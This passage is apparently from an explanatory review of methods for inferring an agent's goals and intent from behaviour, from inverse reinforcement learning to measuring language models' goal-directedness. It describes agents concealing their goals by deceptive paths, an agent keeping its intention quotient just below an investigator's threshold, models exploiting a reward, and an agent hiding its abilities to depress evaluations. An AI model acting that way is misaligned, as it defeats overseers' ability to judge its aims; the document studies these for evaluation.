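| vase-breaker | 844 | 114 | 42 |

The vase-breaker takes C more than twice as often because C is only a little worse than B for that robot. An investigator who saw enough deliveries could tell the robots apart without moving anything. But she would need to be right about the pattern of mistakes, and a network that always takes the same action in the same state makes no random mistakes for her to count.

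Even with this kind of noise, Skalse and colleagues prove that two ambiguities remain. One involves rewards that depend on chance. Suppose one robot gets 1 point when the vase breaks, and a second robot gets 0.9 points for taking route A, 0.3 for B and 0 for C, whatever happens to the vase. For any given route, the two robots have the same expected reward, so they behave identically in the original building, including how often they make mistakes. After the vase has moved, the first robot prefers B and the second still prefers A.

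Skalse and colleagues show that a reward function that fits an agent's behaviour perfectly can be useless for predicting what the agent will do once the transition probabilities change. If the reward may depend on the next state, the function can imply almost any preference among the actions whose effects have changed. An investigator who wants to know what a robot would do in a second building should therefore run its policy there, if she can, rather than predict its behaviour from a goal she inferred in the first.

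The other ambiguity concerns the states an agent passes through on the way to its goal. Suppose a robot gains 5 points on entering a lift and loses 5 on leaving it. Ignoring the discount γ, the two cancel on every journey that doesn't end in the lift, so the robot acts exactly like one that gets no points for either. Changes of this form, called "potential shaping", preserve the best policies in every environment, so moving the lift wouldn't reveal the difference. The robot's behaviour can show that it uses the lift to get somewhere, but not whether it also values being in the lift.

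### A robot that plans as badly as possible

Apart from that limited allowance for mistakes, these results assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, π = *p*(*R*), and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it.

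Any reward function can explain any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy regardless. An observer would normally reject such an explanation as contrived and look for a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and they construct three explanations that do well on this measure:

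| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else |

These pairs are simple because each can be generated by making a small addition to the shortest program that generates any planner and reward that together produce π. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward gives π itself, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three pairs in the table. The program for each pair therefore can't be much longer than the one for the simplest explanation of π.

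A similar construction replaces *R* with its negative and the planner with one that minimises its reward instead of maximising it. The two changes cancel, so the policy stays the same. A robot that wants the vase broken and plans well behaves exactly like a robot that wants the vase intact and plans as badly as it can. Both take A in the original building and B after the move. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as a worse problem than the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found, because no choice of building can separate the two robots.

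They also conjecture that an explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the ones in the table, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what he will pay for chocolate more than what he will pay for wine. Their reasons for the conjecture concern human beings.

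The case is weaker for a courier robot, whose true description may be as short as "take the fastest route". A preference for simple explanations could then slightly favour the true one. If the prior probability halves with each extra bit of program, and the double reversal adds five bits, the straightforward explanation starts out 32 times as probable as the doubly reversed one. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that how to define a reasonable language for this purpose is an open problem.

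They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the agent's planner or reward, which can't come from observation alone. The obvious one is that the agent is reasonably competent. The robot's training record would not prove this, because training rewards behaviour and the two robots behave alike. This assumption seems closer to a rule for using the word "want". If a robot goes after vases wherever they stand, most people would say that it wants to break them, and would see little point in the alternative description. Davidson's principle of charity, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues already rely on, is much the same assumption.

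### Narrowing the possibilities with more environments

If an investigator accepts that the agent is competent, watching it in varied environments can help rule out many candidate goals. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an experimenter who chooses the environments in which she watches the agent. Some ambiguity always remains, but it is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. The experimenter can remove all other ambiguity if she can watch optimal behaviour under every possible set of transition probabilities.

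Amin and Singh use a binary search for this, which the courier's *w* can illustrate. After the robot takes A in both buildings, *w* lies between about −3.33 and 2.22, and the midpoint is −0.56. The investigator builds a course with a 4-minute route that breaks a vase with probability 0.9 and a safe route that takes 4.5 minutes. The robot takes the risky route only if *w* is above −0.56, so its choice halves the range. After eight such tests, she would know what a broken vase is worth to the robot to within about a second of its time.

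That precision depends on the robot choosing perfectly and caring only about time and the vase. An investigator also can't build every course she would like. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who has a limited set of environments and can learn no more than she would by trying them all. Because observing an agent may take a lot of resources, they look for the experiments that shrink the set of possible reward functions fastest.

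Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of data about an agent leave similar ambiguities about its goal if they come from the same environment, so collecting a second kind there may add little. They suggest combining behaviour from several environments, and cite two later studies that found this reduced the ambiguity.

### Choosing test scenarios

An investigator should begin with the rival aims she wants to distinguish. For each possible scenario, she can compute the best policy for the suspected aim and for each rival, then keep the scenarios in which these policies lead to different choices. The software that computes P_max can also compute the best policy for a rival aim such as "deliver the parcel as fast as possible". If a rival aim has several equally good policies, she also needs the lowest and highest quotients those policies can produce.

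The scope of agency is a poor guide to which scenarios to keep. Cano Córdoba and colleagues allow the selection to favour traces with a high scope, but the original building and the one with the moved vase both have a scope of 0.9, and only the second gives evidence of the robot's aim. A high scope ensures that the robot's choice affects the vase, but the investigator must also check that the choice depends on whether the robot cares about the vase.

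For the same reason, she should report the informative scenarios separately. If the robot takes A after the vase has moved, twenty earlier scores of 1 don't support the claim that it was trying to break the vase, because a robot in a hurry would have earned them too. She should also vary how much the robot has to give up, since a test with a two-minute detour would miss a robot willing to spend only one minute on breaking a vase.

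If the robot does switch to B, something other than the chance of breaking the vase may have attracted it. It might use large objects as landmarks, or its training might have rewarded it for passing close to things. The investigator can check by putting an unbreakable copy of the vase in the same place. If the robot chooses B when the real vase is there and A when the copy is, it is responding to the chance of breakage. The test only works if the robot's sensors can tell the two apart.

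## Failed attempts, false beliefs and optimality without intent

An investigator who moves the vase and sees the robot keep to route A may conclude that it wasn't trying to break anything. But the robot may not know that the vase has moved. Suppose it wants the vase broken, cares about nothing else, and plans from a map that still shows the vase in its old place:

| Route | Chance of breaking the vase, on the robot's map | True chance |
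|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 |

The robot follows its map and takes A. In the true model, P_agent is 0 and P_max is 0.9, so its intention quotient for breaking the vase is 0 and its scope of agency is 0.9. Under the thresholds of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, this is evidence of non-intentional behaviour. The quotient for avoiding the breakage is 1, so the robot looks perfectly careful. If the investigator instead uses the robot's own map to compute the quotient for breaking the vase, she gets 1.

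A false map can also make a careful robot look as if it meant to break the vase. If the two columns are swapped, the vase stands beside A but the map shows it beside B. A robot that wants to keep the vase whole then takes A, expecting no risk, and breaks the vase nine times in ten. Its quotient is 1 in the true model and 0 on its own map. When an agent's beliefs are this wrong, closeness to the true optimum is neither necessary nor sufficient for intent.

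Lowering the threshold for intent doesn't solve this. A lower threshold allows for the small errors that trained agents are expected to make, according to Cano Córdoba's thesis, but an agent with an out-of-date map can choose the worst action because it believes that action is the best.

The robot's behaviour after a failed attempt may reveal more about its intent. If it passes the bare spot where the vase used to be and turns back towards B, it probably wasn't just in a hurry, since a hurried robot would have gone on to deliver the parcel. The investigator should let the scenario run past the failure so that the robot can correct its map.

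### Clumsy attempts

An agent can also have correct beliefs and a good plan but slip while carrying it out. Observers are good at inferring the goal anyway. In Meltzoff's study, 18-month-olds worked out what an adult was trying to do even though his hands kept slipping off the toy. How well the quotient detects intent in such cases depends on where in her model the investigator represents the slips.

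Suppose an agent needs ten right choices in a row and slips one time in ten. If the slips count as part of its policy, its quotient over the trace is 0.59, which is too low for a verdict. If they count as part of the world, like a skidding tyre, even the best policy gets all ten choices right only 35% of the time. The agent matches that policy because it always tries to make the right choice. Its quotient is then 1 and its mean scope of agency is 0.58, so the verdict is evidence of intentional behaviour.

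The second treatment is better for judging intent because it measures what the agent tried to do, but it requires a record of the attempt. A robot's log may list motor commands separately from the movements that followed, but a video of a person shows only the movements. Without such a record, an investigator could call any inconvenient choice a slip.

Lack of skill causes a similar problem. Suppose a novice archer hits a distant target 2% of the time, the best archer hits it 60% of the time, and someone who shoots elsewhere never hits it. The novice's quotient is 0.02/0.60, or about 0.03, even if he is trying as hard as he can. If the investigator instead measures the novice's own best hit rate at this target and uses that as the maximum, his quotient is 1.

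### Planners that look only a few steps ahead

Some mistakes come from the planning itself. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that explores a limited number of states, heads for a promising one, and plans again when it gets there or meets something unexpected. The limit varies at random, and moderate values are more likely than very small or very large ones. The agent favours states with a low estimated total cost *f*, which is the cost of reaching the state plus a rough estimate of the cost from there to the goal. It chooses the next state to explore with probability proportional to exp(−*f*/γ), where a larger γ makes the search more random.

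One of their test worlds is a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors. Each key opens only one door, so an agent that doesn't look far enough ahead can lock itself out. A follow-up, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), includes an agent that wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It opens the first door without collecting the other keys it needs and gets stuck at the second.

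The agent could still have got the red gem before it opened that door, but no policy could get it afterwards, so the agent's quotient for the event "the agent gets the red gem" is 0 at the moment of opening. Yet this action revealed the agent's goal to people watching, who named the red gem as soon as the door opened, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. Baker and colleagues' noisy planner, which assumes mostly optimal choices, moved probability from the red gem to the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

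Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their model with the judgements of eight people on ten paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the noisy-optimal model. They also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of a path:

| Test world | Limited planner | Noisy-optimal model | Noisy-optimal model given the paths in advance |
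|---|---|---|---|
| taxi and passenger | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| doors, keys and gems | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| spelling words with blocks | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| attacks on computer servers | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The noisy-optimal model has to compute the best policy for every goal before it can interpret any move. This is feasible for the taxi, which has 125 states, but not for the servers, which have about 10³⁰, so the model's success rate there is no better than guessing among the 20 goals. The last column shows how the model could perform if it were given in advance the states that would matter, information no real observer has.

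The limited planner had an advantage in this comparison, because the same kind of planner had generated the inefficient test paths. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their method on paths made by five people. It ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks.

Alanqary and colleagues add two other kinds of mistake. An agent may occasionally do something it didn't plan, or it may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. In one of their animations, an agent trying to spell "pear" with blocks stacks them as "paer". People recognised the intended word at once, but the noisy-optimal model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

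Their full model had a correlation of 0.87 with the judgements of 18 people in the maze, and 0.86 with those of 27 people in the block world. Simpler models did slightly better than the full model on paths with accidental moves. In the block world, the noisy-optimal model also did well on short-sighted plans, perhaps because the agent corrected them within a move or two.

People could infer goals without being able to explain the errors. When asked about the last animations they had seen, they noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% in the block world, but correctly identified accidental moves only 20% of the time.

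A model that allows for more kinds of error or more subgoals can more easily fit any behaviour to any goal, so it has to assign each error a low probability. At the slip rate of 0.05 that best fitted people's judgements, explaining three moves as slips reduces the likelihood of a goal by a factor of at least 8,000.

### Agents that hide their goal

An agent may also take an inefficient path on purpose, since a detour can make its destination obvious or conceal it. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* describes experiments in which people often identified a goal quickly and correctly from movements that were far from optimal, but took longer with optimal ones. A shortest path to one place is often also a shortest path to another, so it may not show which one the agent is heading for.

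*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) works out how long an agent can keep its destination hidden. In its example, a convoy takes an important person to one of five places while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. The observer considers a place more likely the more the convoy has reduced the distance to it since the start. A step is deceptive if the true destination is not strictly more likely than every other place.

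Suppose a walker on the tiled floor starts at (0,0) and is going to a door at (6,4), while a second door stands at (4,6). Each door is ten steps away. If he first goes to (4,4), every step brings him equally close to both, and he reveals his destination only with his last two steps. He has still taken a shortest path. The general formula for the distance from the true goal within which hiding becomes impossible is

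(*a* + *c* − *b*) / 2,

where *a* is the distance from the start to the true goal, *b* the distance from the start to the decoy, and *c* the distance between the two goals. Here it gives (10 + 4 − 10)/2 = 2. With several decoys, the one that gives the smallest result sets the limit.

Masters and Sardina tested four ways of hiding a goal on 50 problems using maps from computer games. The shortest paths had an average length of 215.9. Paths that went to a decoy first and then to the true goal were always deceptive up to the limit, but their average length was 375.2. A search that avoided every revealing step was just as deceptive, and its paths averaged 248.7, about 15% longer than the shortest paths. Even the shortest paths were deceptive 40% of the time when the agent was halfway to the limit.

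A detour like this has little effect on the intention quotient for a named destination. Suppose each unit of distance carries a 0.1% risk that someone stops the agent. The shortest path then succeeds with probability 0.81 and the deceptive path with probability 0.78. If P_min is 0, the deceptive agent's quotient is 0.97, so the agent would fail the strict test but easily pass the graded one. Deception works better against an observer who has to guess the goal before the agent arrives.

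An agent that knew the investigator's thresholds could keep its quotient at 0.74 in every state. It would give up about a quarter of its possible influence on the event and never trigger a finding of intent. To detect this, the investigator would have to notice that the quotient is always just below the threshold.

Masters and Sardina also assume that the observer doesn't expect deception. An observer who does might find a conveniently ambiguous path suspicious, but many honest walkers would also pass through (4,4).

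Their later paper, *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019), is about what an observer should conclude from behaviour that suits none of the candidate goals. They found that Ramírez and Geffner's formula can give the most likely goal a higher probability as an agent becomes less efficient. Suppose a path's extra cost is 0 if the agent is going to the first of two goals and 2 if it is going to the second. With β = 1, the formula gives scores of 0.5 and 0.12, so the first goal has a probability of 0.81. If the agent walks in a circle that adds 4 to both costs, the scores fall to 0.018 and 0.0025, but the probability of the first goal rises to 0.88, even though the circle is no evidence for either goal.

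To correct this, Masters and Sardina measure how rational the path looks under the most favourable goal:

RM = the maximum, over goals *g*, of (cheapest cost to *g*) / (cheapest cost to *g* given what the agent has done).

A path that is optimal for at least one goal has a score, RM, of 1. The probability of each goal is then proportional to exp(−RM^γ · Δ), where Δ is the extra cost and γ sets how quickly wasted effort reduces the observer's confidence. If each goal was originally ten steps away and γ is 2, the probability of the first goal is 0.88 before the circle and 0.74 after it.

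On a zigzag path in their paper, the old formula gives one goal a probability of 0.98 and later gives another goal 0.995. The new formula gives 0.63 and 0.60 at the same points. They suggest that an observer could also treat a low RM as a sign of possible deception. The walker who went through (4,4) would still go undetected, because his path is optimal and his RM stays at 1.

### Luck, reflexes and evolved routines

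The discussion so far has mostly been about whether an agent can intend an outcome without acting close to optimally for it. An agent can also act optimally for an outcome without intending it, and this can happen in many ways.

An agent can bring about a result it intends by luck. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm imagined a man who plans to kill his uncle for an inheritance. On the way to his uncle's house, the plan makes him so agitated that he drives too fast and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He intended his uncle's death, and his driving may have been close to the best way of causing it at that moment, but few people would say that he killed his uncle intentionally. Many philosophers think that, to do something intentionally, an agent must bring the result about roughly as planned, using some skill or control. An investigator could test for such control by changing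 the pedestrian's position. A driver who was aiming at the pedestrian would adjust his steering, while the nephew would keep driving towards the house.

Reflexes can also be optimal without intent. When something flies towards a person's eye, blinking may be the best way to keep it out, and the eyelid closes before the person can plan anything. The quotient for protecting the eye is high. But people may also blink when they know a sheet of glass is in the way, so the blink fails the counterfactual test of reasons.

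Evolution can produce much longer routines. When an egg rolls out of a greylag goose's nest, the goose stretches out her neck and pulls the egg back with the underside of her bill. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen found that if they took the egg away once she had started, she often continued the movement all the way to the nest. The routine is good at recovering eggs because geese that recovered their eggs left more offspring. The process that would have adapted to different circumstances is in the past, as it is for the frozen neural networks that Kenton and colleagues discuss.

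Some physical systems reach an optimum without any selection. A soap film stretched across a wire frame settles into a shape with a smaller area than any slightly different shape. An investigator could list the possible shapes as actions and give the film a quotient of 1 for having a small area. The scope of agency doesn't show whether a system chooses among the alternatives in her model. If she said the film's true scope was 0 because it couldn't have taken any other shape, she would have to say the same of a neural network with fixed weights and no randomness, which gives only one output for each input.

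How a system responds to obstacles is more useful here. In 1890 the psychologist William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If someone puts a card in the way, the filings press against it and stay there, but Romeo finds a way round a wall. Like the filings, the soap film stays where it is if it has to pass through a larger area to reach the smallest one. A system that moves away from an outcome to reach it later is much harder to explain without a goal, although evolved routines can also include detours.

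### Intentions as commitments within plans

Bratman's theory gives a reason to deny that the goose and the soap film have intentions. He holds that an intention is a commitment within a larger plan, which makes it more than a strong desire or a prediction of what one will do. Someone who intends to fly to Rome on Friday treats the matter as settled unless something important changes. She works out how to get to the airport and turns down invitations to events in her home city that evening.

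He uses these roles to separate the two bombers. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the civilians, while the strategic bomber only has to work out how to hit the factory. Suppose each pilot is also considering a troop movement that would cause the civilians to leave. The terror bomber has to reject it because it would spoil his plan, but the strategic bomber doesn't have that reason to reject it. An investigator can therefore look for intent in an agent's other decisions as well as in the one that caused the harm.

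On Bratman's account, intentions can make behaviour less optimal. People have limited time to think, so they settle on partial plans, fill in the details later, and don't reconsider whenever a slightly better option appears. A robot that keeps to route B when A becomes a minute faster would score lower for speed, although its persistence is a sign of commitment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explicitly treat the partial plans in their model as intentions in Bratman's sense.

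Bratman also denies that people intend everything they do intentionally. In his example, someone plays two linked video games at once, one with each hand, and knows that he can't hit both targets. He tries for both and hits one through skill, which Bratman thinks he does intentionally. But the player's attitude to the two targets was the same, so if he intended to hit one, he intended to hit both, which he knew was impossible. Bratman concludes that the player intended to hit neither. Behaviour that fits a target well may therefore show that an agent was trying to hit it, but not that hitting it was part of a settled plan.

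### Dennett and successful prediction

Dennett thinks that if an observer can reliably predict a system by attributing beliefs and goals to it, there is no further fact to find about whether it really has them. In one of his examples, a programmer complains that a rival chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark helps predict the program's moves, even though the program's code contains no such rule. On this view, a robot can intend to break vases without having a stored commitment to break them.

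The view doesn't make every soap film an agent, because physics predicts the film's shape just as simply as a goal would. The same is true of a falling stone's path. The goose is a better candidate for agency, but the prediction that she will do what helps her eggs begins to fail when someone removes the egg.

McGregor and colleagues (2024) have developed a formal version of Dennett's idea. As Pandžić and colleagues summarise it, an observer can interpret a system in terms of beliefs and goals if its behaviour would be optimal for some goal. Such a description reflects how the observer views the system and isn't a property of the system itself. The robot with the old map counts as optimal, given its beliefs. But if the observer may choose both the beliefs and the goal, almost anything counts as optimal, so she needs a further standard, such as the length of the description.

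Suppose two robots behave identically in every possible situation. One stores a plan to break the vase and works out how to carry it out, and the other looks up each action in a table. Someone who follows Bratman can say that only the first has an intention, because only the first reasons from a commitment. For Dennett, this difference in internal machinery doesn't by itself settle whether each robot has an intention. An investigator can't tell the robots apart from their behaviour, so the disagreement affects her work only if she can look inside them.

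### Five measures without an assumed goal

Pandžić and colleagues try to keep Bratman's idea of commitment while using only observable behaviour. Their five measures correspond to features that they expect intentional action to have, based on research in neuroscience:

| Feature | What it measures | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| conflict | uncertainty about the next action, given the events just before it | fairly high |
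| control | how far events made the action less likely when the agent did it anyway | well above zero |
| memory | how much past actions reveal about the next one | high |
| endogeny | how much any single event reveals about the next action, given the previous action | close to zero |
| complexity | how much events reveal together beyond what they reveal separately | high |

Control is the only one of these measures that applies to a particular occasion. Suppose a woman walks straight to work 90% of the time, but only 45% of the time when there is a banknote on the pavement. If she walks past a banknote today, her control is −log₂(0.45/0.90), or 1 bit, because she did what she was going to do despite a distraction.

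Two lights give a simple example of complexity. Suppose an agent crosses the road only when exactly one of them is on, and each is on half the time, independently of the other. Neither light alone gives any information about whether the agent will cross, but together they give 1 bit, which is enough to predict it with certainty.

Pandžić and colleagues don't treat any single feature as enough for an action to count as intentional. In their account, someone who chooses by throwing a die scores high on conflict but low on the other features. They expect a reflex to score low on every feature, and a learning agent that plans with a model of its surroundings to score high on memory, endogeny and complexity, strong on control and medium on conflict. The account is untested, and they give no values that would separate intentional from unintentional action.

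The formulas also have awkward consequences. If the woman were so committed that she *always* walked past banknotes, a banknote would not make walking on any less likely, and her control score would be 0. The measure detects resistance to a distraction that sometimes works, so it misses an agent that nothing distracts. Conflict and complexity also trade off against each other when they use the same events. In the example with two lights, complexity is at its maximum, 1 bit, but anyone who sees both lights can predict the action, so conflict is 0.

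Since the measures don't use a true optimum, a false map causes them no difficulty, although they still don't identify the robot's goal.

### Using the agent's own beliefs

Computing P_min, P_agent and P_max from what the agent believed solves the problem of the false map. It also helps with Chisholm's nephew, who thought his uncle was at home. By his own beliefs, running over the pedestrian would not help kill his uncle.

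Comparing an agent with the best plan given its beliefs doesn't solve the problem of short-sighted planning. The agent that locked itself out may have known where every key and door was. If so, the best plan given its beliefs was still to collect the keys first, and its quotient stays at 0. The investigator would have to compare it with the best plan it could have found in the time it had, which means modelling how it searches as well as what it believes. An agent that hides its goal may have accurate beliefs, so taking them into account wouldn't change the result. For a reflex or a soap film, the investigator would have to invent beliefs that play no part in what happens.

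The main drawback is that the investigator has to find out what the agent believed. Suppose the vase has moved from route A to route B, and a robot takes A. The robot may be in a hurry, whichever map it has. It may want to break the vase and have the old map, or want to protect the vase and have the correct one. A is optimal given the robot's map in all three cases, so the investigator can't tell from the route which one is true.

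She therefore needs evidence about the map that doesn't depend on the suspected goal. The robot may store the map in a file. Its camera may have recorded the vase in the new place, although that doesn't prove the network used the image. She can also give the robot a different task and see whether it steers round the spot where the vase used to stand.

Uncertain beliefs also make the calculation much larger. If an agent is unsure about 20 yes-or-no facts, there are over a million combinations, and its best action may depend on how likely it thinks each combination is.

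Computing the quotient from a robot's own beliefs also risks excusing too much. A robot that never updates its map can break one vase after another and keep a quotient of 0. It would help to report the quotient computed from the facts as well. For the careful robot with the false map, the quotient is 0 by its beliefs and 1 by the facts, and the investigator would next find out why the map was wrong and whether the robot, or the people who built it, should have checked it.

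## When the best policy cannot be computed

The crosswalk model is small enough for an ordinary computer to calculate P_min and P_max. A real street has too many states to list, and so does a language model that reads web pages and types commands, because each state includes all the text the model has read so far. An investigator can still ask how close such an agent came to the best it could have done, but she has to estimate the probabilities instead of calculating them exactly.

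### Three requirements and their substitutes

Cano Córdoba and colleagues state what their method needs and suggest what an investigator might use instead:

| Requirement | Substitute | Source of error |
|---|---|---|
| a correct model of the environment | a realistic simulator, or a "digital twin" (a detailed virtual copy of a physical system) | simulated people and machines don't behave quite like real ones |
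| the agent as a policy in that model | a policy built by sampling the neural network's decisions, at least in the relevant states | the copy may differ from the network |
| exact probabilities | statistical model checking, which runs a simulation many times and counts how often the event happens | chance variation between runs |

The time for an exact calculation grows only polynomially with the size of the model, but the model can grow very fast. A second pedestrian, free to stand in any of 976 places on the crosswalk street, could multiply the number of states by 976.

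More computing power doesn't correct a bad simulator. If simulated pedestrians jump out of the way more often than real ones, a million runs will give a precise estimate of the collision probability that is too low. The investigator can find this error only by comparing the simulator with recordings of real streets, and recordings of the last second before a collision are scarce.

### How many runs are enough

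Chance variation is easier to control. To estimate P_agent, the investigator starts the simulation in the state she is interested in, lets the agent act, and records whether the event happens. If the true probability is *p*, the estimate from *n* runs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For it to fall within 0.05 of *p* in 95% of cases, she needs about

*n* = 1.96² · *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.05².

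The number of runs needed is largest when *p* is 0.5, at 385. Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't rely on a normal approximation, gives a safe figure of 738. Neither figure depends on how many states the world has, which is the main advantage of sampling. The crosswalk verdict used 21 traces of six states each, so 385 runs for every state would total about 48,500. At one second per run, that takes 13 or 14 hours.

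But an error of 0.05 may be too large. The scope of agency averaged 0.18 in the original crosswalk accident, and at that value an error of 0.05 in P_agent changes the intention quotient by 0.28. Keeping the error in the quotient below 0.05 would take about 11,900 runs per state. Rare events need even more runs. If a collision happens once in 10,000 journeys, 385 runs will usually contain none, and estimating its probability to within a tenth of its value takes about 3.8 million.

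Counting runs also measures only one policy at a time, so to estimate P_max and P_min the investigator has to search for good policies. For example, she can train one new agent to cause the event and another to avoid it. Neither is likely to be perfect, so her estimate of P_max will tend to be too low and her estimate of P_min too high. Suppose the true values are 0.9 and 0.1 and P_agent is 0.6, which gives a quotient of 0.63 and no verdict. If the agent trained to cause the event manages only 0.7, the quotient rises to 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, and she finds intent only because her search was poor. If instead the agent trained to avoid the event gets no lower than 0.3, the quotient falls to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

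A search can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose she tries 100 policies that all have a true probability of 0.5, runs each 385 times and keeps the one with the highest count. Her estimate for that policy will be about 0.56, because she has picked the luckiest one. She can remove this error by running the chosen policy again and using only the new runs.

### Copying a neural network

The investigator can often estimate P_agent by running the network inside the simulator, without extracting a policy. She needs an extracted policy only if she wants to calculate the probability exactly in a smaller model.

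One state in that model may represent many camera images. If the model records positions in whole metres, the network might brake for a pedestrian 5.1 m away and accelerate for one 5.4 m away, although the model puts both in the same state. The copy must then use the same action for both or randomise between the two, with probabilities that depend on which images the investigator sampled.

If the disagreements were independent, a copy that agrees with the network 99% of the time would reproduce all six decisions of the crosswalk trace about 94% of the time. But ordinary driving includes very few of the moments before a collision, so an investigator who measures agreement on ordinary driving will hardly notice mistakes the copy makes then. She should test the copy on those moments separately.

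Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest that when an analyst can only observe an agent, inverse reinforcement learning might supply the agent's policy, if the result is accurate enough. This risks circularity because the technique usually assumes that the agent is nearly optimal for some reward. A policy rebuilt from the inferred reward may therefore lack the shortfalls that the quotient should measure.

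### Comparing a language model with its own abilities

A language model may fall short of the best policy because it isn't trying or because it isn't able to do better. As with the novice archer, one remedy is to compare it with the best that it could do itself. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, apply this idea to language models. They call a model goal-directed to the extent that it uses the abilities it has towards a goal it has been given, and they object that earlier measures, including maximum-entropy goal-directedness, don't separate this from ability. Their score is

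GD = (E[*R*_agent] − E[*R*_random]) / (E[*R*_able] − E[*R*_random]),

where E[*R*] is the average result on the task. *R*_agent is the model's own result, *R*_random is the result of choosing actions at random, and *R*_able is the best result open to an agent with the same relevant abilities.

The formula has the same form as the intention quotient, but 0 now stands for random behaviour instead of the most avoidant policy, so a model that does worse than chance gets a negative score. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's abilities.

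Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, which are 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm high. A random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair is 17 cm. One model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages 16.2 cm, so it gains 1.2 cm over a random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm and scores 0.67. Another model measures badly and could average only 16.2 cm. It does so and scores 1, although its towers are no taller on average than the first model's.

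To find *R*_able, Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the model on each part alone. All the tasks used three, four or five virtual blocks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| information gathering | build the tallest two-block tower, using noisy measurements | estimating a block's height |
| cognitive effort | divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, selecting the best |
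| plan and execute | work out the same two towers and build them | the same three, and building a specified arrangement |
| combined | do all of this without knowing the heights | all five |

In the plan-and-execute task, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply from the environment had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

They then simulated an agent that used its abilities fully. For the two-block tower, the simulation took the real heights, added errors the model had made when asked only to estimate heights, and picked the two blocks that now looked tallest. They repeated this 10,000 times.

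### Models that stopped measuring too soon

They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, though both seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on the information-gathering and combined tasks, by a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. Most of the other models clearly fell short on at least some tasks.

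The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. Each measurement had a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. An agent that measures a 9 cm block and a 10 cm block once each will put them in the wrong order about 23% of the time. Measuring each block nine times would reduce that to about 1%.

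Goal-directedness also differed from success. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high for goal-directedness on it because they built the towers about as well as their results on separate tests predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the other models on the full task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

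Long conversations can make a language model perform worse, but length didn't fully explain the shortfall. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the separate steps within one conversation, the models generally did better than when they tackled the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but the encouragement didn't bring it close to what its abilities allowed.

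The method assumes that the model uses its full ability in the separate tests. If it doesn't, the method will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. This is a real concern because Everitt and colleagues also use the number of measurements in the height test as a sign of goal-directedness, which implies that the test measures effort as well as skill. The models in the study are also old now, and the researchers left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies.

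The score concerns only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may stop measuring early because it also aims to be brief. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) studies goals that models choose for themselves. In that study, people mostly explored the task broadly and made steady progress, while some models exploited the reward and others did badly throughout.

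An investigator who suspects a harmful aim could openly ask the agent to bring about the harmful event in a simulator, then use its success rate in place of P_max. If the agent refused or hid what it can do, this figure would be too low, and its ordinary behaviour would look closer to its best effort than it was.

### Comparing an agent with its decoded map

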